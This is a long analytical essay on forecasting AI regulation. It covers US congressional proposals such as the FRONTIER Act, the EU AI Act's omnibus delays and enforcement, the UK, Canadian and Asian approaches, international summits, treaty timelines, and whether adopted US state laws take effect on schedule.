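Three cases are only a rough guide, but they suggest that an AI provision needs support from the president and both parties in Congress, even when it is attached to a bill that is certain to pass.

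A year later, Congress was again considering stricter chip controls for the defense bill, and The Washington Sun reported on 3 December 2026 that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval for them. If the controls become law over the White House's objections, forecasters should noticeably raise their estimates of the chance that other contested AI rules can be attached to defense bills. If Congress drops the controls again, or adds them with Trump's approval, those estimates should hardly change, because either outcome would be consistent with the 2025 cases.

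Even if Congress passed chip controls in a defense bill, that would be only partial evidence that it could pass rules for frontier developers the same way. Chip controls bind the companies that sell hardware, and many members see them as a defense against China. A duty to audit models fits less naturally in a defense bill and falls to different committees.

### The 2026 proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June. The draft uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws. Its main duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier model developers with revenue above $50 million would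 have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at risk.

The draft's audit requirements are stricter than those in any of the state laws. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. Unlike auditors in Illinois, these auditors would also judge whether the developer's framework was good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The auditors could recommend changes and refer violations to the attorney general but couldn't stop a release.

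A developer could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a month-long violation could cost up to $30 million. California caps the penalty at $1 million for the whole violation. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law after opting in to receive developers' reports.

In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models. They would keep laws on how companies deploy and use AI, and laws that apply to everyone. The federal duties and the preemption would both expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Preemption would start at once, but developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. States could therefore lose some of their rules months before the federal rules began, and the federal framework duty might last only two years. A forecast that federal law will require audits in 2030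 would depend on Congress passing a second act.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft bill the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. According to a report carried by ArcaMax, the industry group NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime".

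On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft's frontier provisions, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would let the secretary of commerce issue emergency orders suspending the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to BillTrack50, only "very large" developers would need ongoing assessments by licensed auditors.

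According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a developer could respond to an emergency order by demanding a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. Violating the rules on emergency orders could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime. The bill would preempt new state duties on catastrophic risk, such as audits and incident reports, but leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states.

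LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan revised her proposals in November, after the election. The July bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so forecasters should check whether a question is about that bill or a similar law.

In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters described their plans in September, before any text was public. According to Stan, developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a release, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models, but the negotiators had not settled who would run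 the tests.

By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said that without an agreement, any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

That same day, 29 September, Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, but Cruz's objection ended the attempt (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards, and would require developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

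Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also said federal standards must address the "patchwork of state laws". His objections show the bargaining positions more clearly than the failed request does.

| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcement | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits twice a year | Up to $1 million per violation per day; federal and state attorneys general can sue | Displaces laws on model development for three years |
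| FRONTIER Act (July) | Safety frameworks; licensed assessments for very large developers | Emergency orders, with fines up to $10 million per violation per day | Bars new state duties on catastrophic risk |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune (September) | Duty of care; form of testing unsettled | Government can block a release; company can go to court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Warner (September) | Access 45 days before release, safety plans, incident reports | Board sets binding standards | No override, judging by Cruz's objection |

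All three proposals with a Republican author would displace some state law. More surprisingly, the FRONTIER Act and the plans of a Republican committee chair include an emergency power to hold back a dangerous model, which governors kept out of the state laws. This may be because companies worry less about a single federal authority than about several state ones, or because the proposals are at an early stage. The California and New York bills still contained release bans at that stage too. Judging by the state record, the emergency power seems less likely to survive than the frameworks and incident reports.

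### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January and will choose the committee chairs, so Cruz will no longer be able to keep a bill out of markup. They will also decide which bills reach the floor, and Warner's bill or a successor could get a vote within weeks if their leaders wanted one. In September the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, promised only that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

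Congressional control also gives a party powers that don't require passing a law. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, notes that committees can subpoena documents and testimony from companies. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, adds spending negotiations and the power to block the president's nominees. Hearings on frontier AI are therefore much easier to predict than legislation.

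Ending debate in the Senate still takes 60 votes, and the president can still veto bills. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the morning after the election, that Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end debate and, if every member voted, 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

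Finding four looks feasible. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, already supports mandatory testing before release, and he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill in September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). It is much harder to find 11 senators and 29 representatives who will defy a president of their own party.

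A forecaster shouldn't treat the 60-vote threshold and the veto as independent, because both depend on Trump's position. If he endorses a bill, at least four Republican senators will almost certainly vote for it. If he opposes it, four may still vote for it, but that won't be enough to override his veto. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about what Trump will accept. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but this would matter little for AI because Trump would veto the additional bills they passed.

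Senators also disagree about whether to create a new AI committee, which might take over work now divided among Commerce, Judiciary and others. If it could approve bills, AI legislation would have a chair whose main job was to pass it. But the existing chairs would have to give up authority, and some of them will have waited years for their posts. When the Senate reorganized its oversight of homeland security in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, it left large parts of the subject with the old committees. If the new committee could only hold hearings, it would barely change the odds of a law. An argument over its powers could delay a law by a few months.

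### The case for a federal law and the case against

Hashim makes the strongest case that a law is coming. He expects Congress to pass one stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. It would set strict safety standards, require developers to get their most powerful models tested and approved, and displace less state law. He argues that Democrats will have less need to compromise because of their large majorities, and that Republicans will be readier to break with Trump after a heavy election defeat. He also expects AI companies to soften their opposition, because they don't want to anger Congress or a possible Democratic president after 2028. He thinks Trump, who hates losing, might then sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier.

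The accord that Trump and the companies signed in September offers some support for this. Roll Call reports that the accord's text allows for the companies' promised steps to become binding rules later. But Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when reporters asked him on the day of the signing why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves.

Londono (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same election. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, he stresses that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation, and he sees this as an opportunity for a modest law. If he is right, Democrats can pass a law, but only one with weaker duties than Hashim expects.

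Democrats might then prefer to wait for a president who would sign more. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argues that they can't wait until 2028 to write AI rules. Whether her colleagues agree depends partly on preemption, because a Democrat who gives up state audits in exchange for a weak federal law could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

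The journalist Casey Newton cites social media as a precedent for Congress failing to regulate a technology. As Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes his argument, members of both parties demanded rules for social media after the 2016 election, but Congress never passed meaningful ones and left the matter largely to judges and juries. The comparison is imperfect because several AI companies are asking for regulation. But their requests had not persuaded Washington to act by September, when PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described them as running into "political intransigence".

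Hashim is more convincing about Congress than about Trump. The election gave Democrats control of the agenda and made 60 Senate votes achievable, but his argument that Trump would sign a bill relies on guesses about how Trump will react to defeat. Evidence from before the election, including the December 2025 order and Cruz's demands, suggests that Trump would insist on broad preemption of state law, while Hashim expects the preemption to be narrow. A federal frontier AI law is therefore clearly more likely than a federal law that requires approval before release, and both would become more likely if the White House offered its own text.

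The timing is the weakest part of Hashim's forecast. The defense bill due at the end of 2027 would give negotiators a deadline they don't have in the spring, so a question that closes in April deserves a much lower probability than one that closes in January 2028.

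## Forecasting rules in Europe, Asia and by treaty

The main uncertainty about a bill in Congress is whether it will pass, while for a proposal in the European Union it is more often what the final law will say and when companies will have to obey it. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose most EU laws, and it usually secures some support from member states first. Most of its proposals therefore become law, so the 1.7% base rate for bills in Congress would be far too low for them. Some proposals still fail, such as the directive on liability for AI that the Commission proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025.

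### How general-purpose models got into the EU's AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, each agreed on their own version and then negotiated a joint text in meetings called trilogues. They reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the act became law that June, 38 months after the proposal.

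The European Parliament calculated that laws needing only one reading in its 2014–2019 term took about 18 months on average, while those that went to a second reading took more than three years. Contested digital laws tend to take longer than the 18-month average. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, took 22 months, and the General Data Protection Regulation took 51. Two to four years is a better starting estimate for such laws.

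What a law covers can change between proposal and adoption, as it did over the three years it took to pass the EU's AI Act. The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and had no duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in June 2023 Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of the models behind such products. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct that November. The final compromise kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk".

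The act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Commission guidelines set a far lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for a model that can generate language to count as general-purpose, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A forecaster in 2021 could have predicted with some confidence that the act would pass, but nothing in the text at the time suggested that its most important rules for frontier developers were still missing.

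### The omnibus: which dates moved

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. Eight practices, including social scoring, became illegal in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus on AI.

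Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The Council announced its approval on 29 June (CADE Project, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, 2026).

| Duty or power | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
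|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

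A forecaster could have predicted the new high-risk dates from the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted these duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council both rejected this conditional mechanism in favour of fixed dates. They chose the Commission's proposed deadlines as those dates. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the provisional agreement already included them.

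Parliament proposed a deadline of 2 November 2026 for marking AI-generated content, while the Commission and the Council wanted 2 February 2027. Cuatrecasas notes that the final date matches neither proposal. It falls between the two, though, and a forecaster who knows the opening positions in a trilogue can usually treat them as the limits of the likely result.

That rule works for dates and numbers but doesn't predict which new subjects lawmakers will add. The omnibus also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a ban the Commission had not proposed. The Council and Parliament each added one in March 2026, two months after users of xAI's chatbot Grok caused an outcry by making such images. As with general-purpose models, lawmakers addressed something that had happened since the Commission wrote its proposal.

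The omnibus took only eight months because, without a deal, the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August 2026 without the standards. The amendments entered into force less than a week before that date. When Congress fails to agree, existing law simply continues. A deadline is therefore a much better reason to expect a deal when new duties will take effect without one than when nothing will change.

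The EU could postpone the high-risk duties again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. If the standards are late again, the institutions will face the same choice in 2027. If another omnibus took as long to pass as the last one, it would have to be proposed by about the end of March. A later proposal could still pass in time, because in 2025 the EU took only seven weeks to postpone its rules on corporate sustainability reporting.

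### Enforcing the rules for general-purpose models

The EU's delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the omnibus was still under negotiation. A headline about the EU "delaying the AI Act" could therefore easily have misled someone forecasting rules for frontier developers. The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models a year after the duties on those models began to apply (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

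The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under the US state laws. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, and the rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

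The first fine could come between September 2027 and November 2028, counting from August 2026, if the Commission takes as long as it did under two other digital laws. It fined Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act 13 months after their duties began, and it took 27 months to fine its first platform, X, under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may be slower. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

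With only two precedents, a 15% chance that the Commission will fine a general-purpose model developer by the end of 2027 seems reasonable. The Commission normally announces formal proceedings months before a fine, so if it has announced none by the summer of 2027, the estimate should fall to almost zero.

### Britain's missing bill and Canada's dead one

In Britain a government with a majority can pass nearly any bill it introduces, so forecasting a law mostly means forecasting whether ministers will introduce it. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out plans for new laws, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). That wording stopped short of promising a bill, and the government didn't publish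 one.

The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill either (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in October Burnham's government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

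Burnham then told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that common international principles should come before a national law. He hopes to agree them at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might need to start work on safeguards earlier. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that there is no timetable for a bill.

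A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a frontier AI law, including a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He worried that Britain might pass one and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also fear that the government's AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026). The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU already sets such terms, but its market is much larger and developers would be more reluctant to leave it.

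A forecaster could put the chance that Britain passes a frontier AI act by the end of 2027 at 3%, based on a 4% chance that ministers introduce a bill early enough and a 75% chance that it then passes in time. A serious incident or a new business secretary could quickly raise the 4%. In 2024 a forecast of 50% might have been reasonable, so the promise of a bill turned out to be a poor predictor of legislation.

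Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of C-27, a larger bill on privacy. The act would have set duties for "high-impact" systems but left many of those duties to be defined later by regulation. Critics objected to this, and in late 2023 the minister proposed extensive amendments, including duties for general-purpose systems. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Trudeau announced his resignation and had the session of Parliament ended, which killed every unfinished government bill. After the April election, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation.

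Trudeau led a minority government, which could not force the bill through and could have fallen at any time. A forecast for a government bill in such a parliament therefore needs to include the chance that the session ends before the bill passes. C-27 had been before Parliament for nearly 31 months, so by late 2024 a forecaster had more reason to watch the government's survival than the committee's amendments.

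### China, South Korea and Japan

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, makes the country's main AI rules, usually with other ministries. It publishes a draft, takes comments and issues the final version without a vote in the legislature. It has regulated one subject after another this way.

| Subject of the rule | Draft | In effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 months |
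| "Deep synthesis", including deepfakes | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months |
| Public generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months |

A published draft is therefore strong evidence that a rule will bind companies within about a year. The table includes only drafts that became rules, so it is a better guide to how quickly drafts become rules than to how many do. The wording can also change before a rule is final. The draft on generative AI required content to be true and accurate, while the final version required only that providers take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted services not offered to the public in China.

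A Chinese AI statute is much harder to predict. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but China still has no such law, and the Caixin report on faster work gives no reason to expect one within months. Officials lose little by waiting because they can already regulate each new product by other means. For 2027, the probability should be low for a question about "a Chinese AI law" but close to 100% for a question about "a new binding Chinese rule on AI".

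South Korea's legislature passed a general law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. Both main parties supported it, even though lawmakers had impeached the president less than two weeks earlier. It took effect on 22 January 2026, but the science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, which cannot exceed 30 million won (about $20,000). The act leaves important details to a decree, which sets the computing threshold for the safety duties on the most capable models at 10²⁶ operations.

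A question on whether the Korean act would be in force in 2026 should have resolved yes, but forecasters should have given only about a 1% chance that the ministry would fine a developer that year. The ministry can extend the grace period without a new vote, so a forecast for 2027 depends more on the ministry's announcements than on the National Assembly.

Japan's AI Promotion Act passed in May 2025, three months after the cabinet submitted it. It requires the government to support AI research and use, and to draw up a national plan. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the act contains no fines. If a company's AI causes harm, officials can investigate and give advice. Japan's government, like Canada's, lacked a majority in the lower house at the time, but the opposition had little reason to block a law with so few burdens. The act's quick passage was a sign of how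 little it required of companies, much as a developer's endorsement of a bill can be in the United States.

### Summits, declarations and talks

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and each produced a declaration.

| Summit | Signatories of the main declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
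| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |

A big summit will almost certainly end with a text that, like these four, imposes no duty on developers. It is fairly uncertain whether both Washington and Beijing will sign it. Smaller groups produce texts just as readily. Six countries and ten companies backed the Paris Call of November 2026, and a summit in Barbados issued a Bridgetown Call to Action two weeks later.

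This record should inform forecasts about Britain's proposed Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. G20 leaders nearly always issue a declaration, although the United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg. There seems to be a 60% chance that the 2027 summit endorses something with the compact's name. The chance that it commits every member to require independent testing is probably below 5%, especially since Britain's business secretary opposes making such tests a legal duty.

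At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. A "framework" could range from a treaty to a General Assembly resolution, which needs only a majority and is not binding. The General Assembly will quite likely adopt a resolution by November 2027 that welcomes a framework or starts work on one.

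Guterres set a similar deadline in July 2023, when he called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. On 24 November 2026, he was still urging countries to begin negotiating one (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). His term ends on 31 December, so someone else will have to press governments to meet the new deadline.

The United States and China have made more concrete progress on a narrower subject. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as saying "in November 2026". A meeting in October would have satisfied only the American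 version, so anyone writing a forecasting question about the deadline would have had to choose between the two.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Xi and President Biden agreed to an earlier dialogue in November 2023, which led to one formal meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, the two presidents also affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Given this record, further talks and a working alert channel are plausible in 2027, but an agreed limit on AI development is very unlikely.

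### How long treaties take

Arms-control and environmental treaties give a base rate for how long a binding agreement might take. The starting dates below are partly a matter of judgment, because the first serious call for a treaty is rarely obvious.

| Treaty | Early call or first formal step | Opened for signature | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1963 | 9 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 10 |
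| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1972 | 4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1993 | 25 |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | 1981 | 1985 | 4 |
| UN climate convention | 1988 | 1992 | 4 |
| Landmine ban | 1992 | 1997 | 5 |
| High Seas Treaty | 2004 | 2023 | 19 |

The median is seven years and the mean is ten. None of the eight treaties was ready in under three years, because governments need time to agree on who will negotiate and then on what to negotiate. A constant hazard with a mean of ten years therefore gives far too high a chance, 1 − e^(−1/10) or 9.5%, that a treaty will be ready within a year of the first call. The table also leaves out every treaty that governments called for but never signed, so the true odds are lower than it suggests.

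The one existing treaty on AI fits the pattern. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began exploring a convention on AI in 2019 and opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, lets each state choose how to apply its principles to private companies, and sets no limits for frontier models.

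Governments can move much faster after a disaster. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident on 26 April 1986, states had adopted a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They could start from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before, and the convention only required them to share information. A treaty on reporting AI incidents could also be adopted quickly after a disaster, with the US-China alert channel as its model.

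Suppose there is a 5% chance of an AI accident on that scale by mid-2027, and a 20% chance that governments would respond by opening a binding treaty for signature before Guterres's deadline. The chance of a treaty prompted by an accident is then 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. If the chance of a treaty without such an accident adds another 0.5%, the forecast for a binding AI treaty by November 2027 is about 1.5%, mostly from the accident scenario.

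## Whether an adopted US rule takes effect

In May 2024, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed the first broad state AI law in the United States. Its duties were due to begin in February 2026 but never did. After a governor signs a bill, a forecaster still has to estimate the chance that it will bind companies on its stated date.

A signed rule can fail if the legislature postpones, amends or repeals it, if Congress displaces it, if a court blocks it, or if it takes effect but no one enforces it. An unenforced rule is still legally binding, so non-enforcement matters mainly for questions about what companies will do or pay.

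A small set of state AI laws gives a rough base rate for the stated date.

| Law | Signed | Stated date | Months between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | 20 | Postponed, then replaced |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | August 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 17 | On time |
| California law on labelling AI content | September 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 15 | Postponed to August 2026 |
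| California law on disclosing training data | September 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 15 | On time |
| Texas AI governance act | June 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 6 | On time |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 | On time |

Four of the six laws took effect on time. Both laws that slipped had waits of at least 15 months, which gave opponents another full legislative session to change them. The list is far from complete, but reasonable starting estimates are a 50% chance that a law with a long wait takes effect on time and a 90% chance for one with a short wait.

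### Colorado's moving date

Colorado's act covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he wrote that he had reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. A month later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor publicly promised to revise it.

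A bill to do that failed in May 2025. Polis called a special session in August, but legislators again couldn't agree on the substance and moved the date to 30 June 2026 instead. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act, and the Justice Department joined the case. On 14 May Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which has a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new act is narrower (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its outcomes.

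The best warning that Colorado's act might not begin on time and unchanged came within a month of the signing, when the governor, the attorney general and the sponsor all promised to change it. After such a promise, a forecaster should put the chance that a law will begin on time and unchanged well below 50%. MultiState (2025) counted 33 broad consumer protection bills similar to Colorado's act in other states that year and reported that such bills had made little progress, so Colorado's companies could argue that they alone faced these costs. The failed revision in May 2025 left the critics unsatisfied with nine months to go before the February start date, so it was weaker evidence of an on-time start than it may have seemed.

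The new date is much less likely to change. Colorado's next regular session starts after 1 January, so postponing the act again would take a special session or a court order within weeks. As of early December, a 95% chance that the duties begin on time seems reasonable.

Enforcement is less certain. Weiser's office published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for twelve more months after the final rules appear. The office kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement decisions. Weiser's last term ends in January, so his successor will make most of those decisions. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October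 Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit against the old act. A fine in the first half of 2027 is therefore unlikely even if the duties begin on time.

The repeated changes have confused people who write about the law. On 8 June 2026, more than three weeks after the repeal, *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the repealed act would take effect in 22 days. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal against state AI laws singled out the same act.

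### Lawsuits against state AI laws

In January 2026 the Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force that the previous month's executive order had called for. The order alone can't displace a state law, so the task force has to convince a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal one. (In November the department created another task force, which coordinates cases against people who misuse AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Questions about "the department's AI task force" now need to specify which one.)

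Challengers can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. Frontier developers sell the same model everywhere, so a rule in California affects what people in Ohio can use. But this argument is hard to win against a law that treats local and outside companies alike, as the frontier laws do. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork production, even though most of the farms it affected were in other states.

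Free speech is a more promising argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The court thought the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A challenger could argue that requiring companies to publish a framework on catastrophic risk does the same. California would answer that the framework contains facts about how a company tests its own product, and courts are more lenient about requirements to disclose facts. The appeals court's decisions bind federal judges in California but not in New York or Illinois, so the three frontier laws could fare differently.

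xAI has brought three of the main cases:

- It sued over California's training data law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports its argument that the law is unconstitutional and destroys trade secrets. The law took effect three days later, and in March 2026 a judge refused to block it.
- Its April 2026 suit against Colorado targeted an act that the state replaced within weeks. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.
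- It also challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. A judge was still considering whether to block the ban on 20 August, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

In Minnesota, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The filing gives the judge the government's view without making the government a party to the case, so it's a much smaller commitment than a lawsuit.

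None of these suits concerns a frontier safety law. OpenAI and Anthropic have supported such laws, which leaves fewer companies that are both entitled to sue and want to. A challenge could still come from xAI, an industry group or the Justice Department. Filing a suit doesn't suspend a law, and neither does a federal brief supporting the challenger. Only a judge's order, or a state's agreement to hold off on enforcement, warrants a large change to a forecast.

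### California's first year of enforcement

SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026, but outsiders can observe little of what it has done. Developers publish their safety frameworks on their own websites. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Incident reports also go to Cal OES and stay confidential, but from 2027 Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary of them every year.

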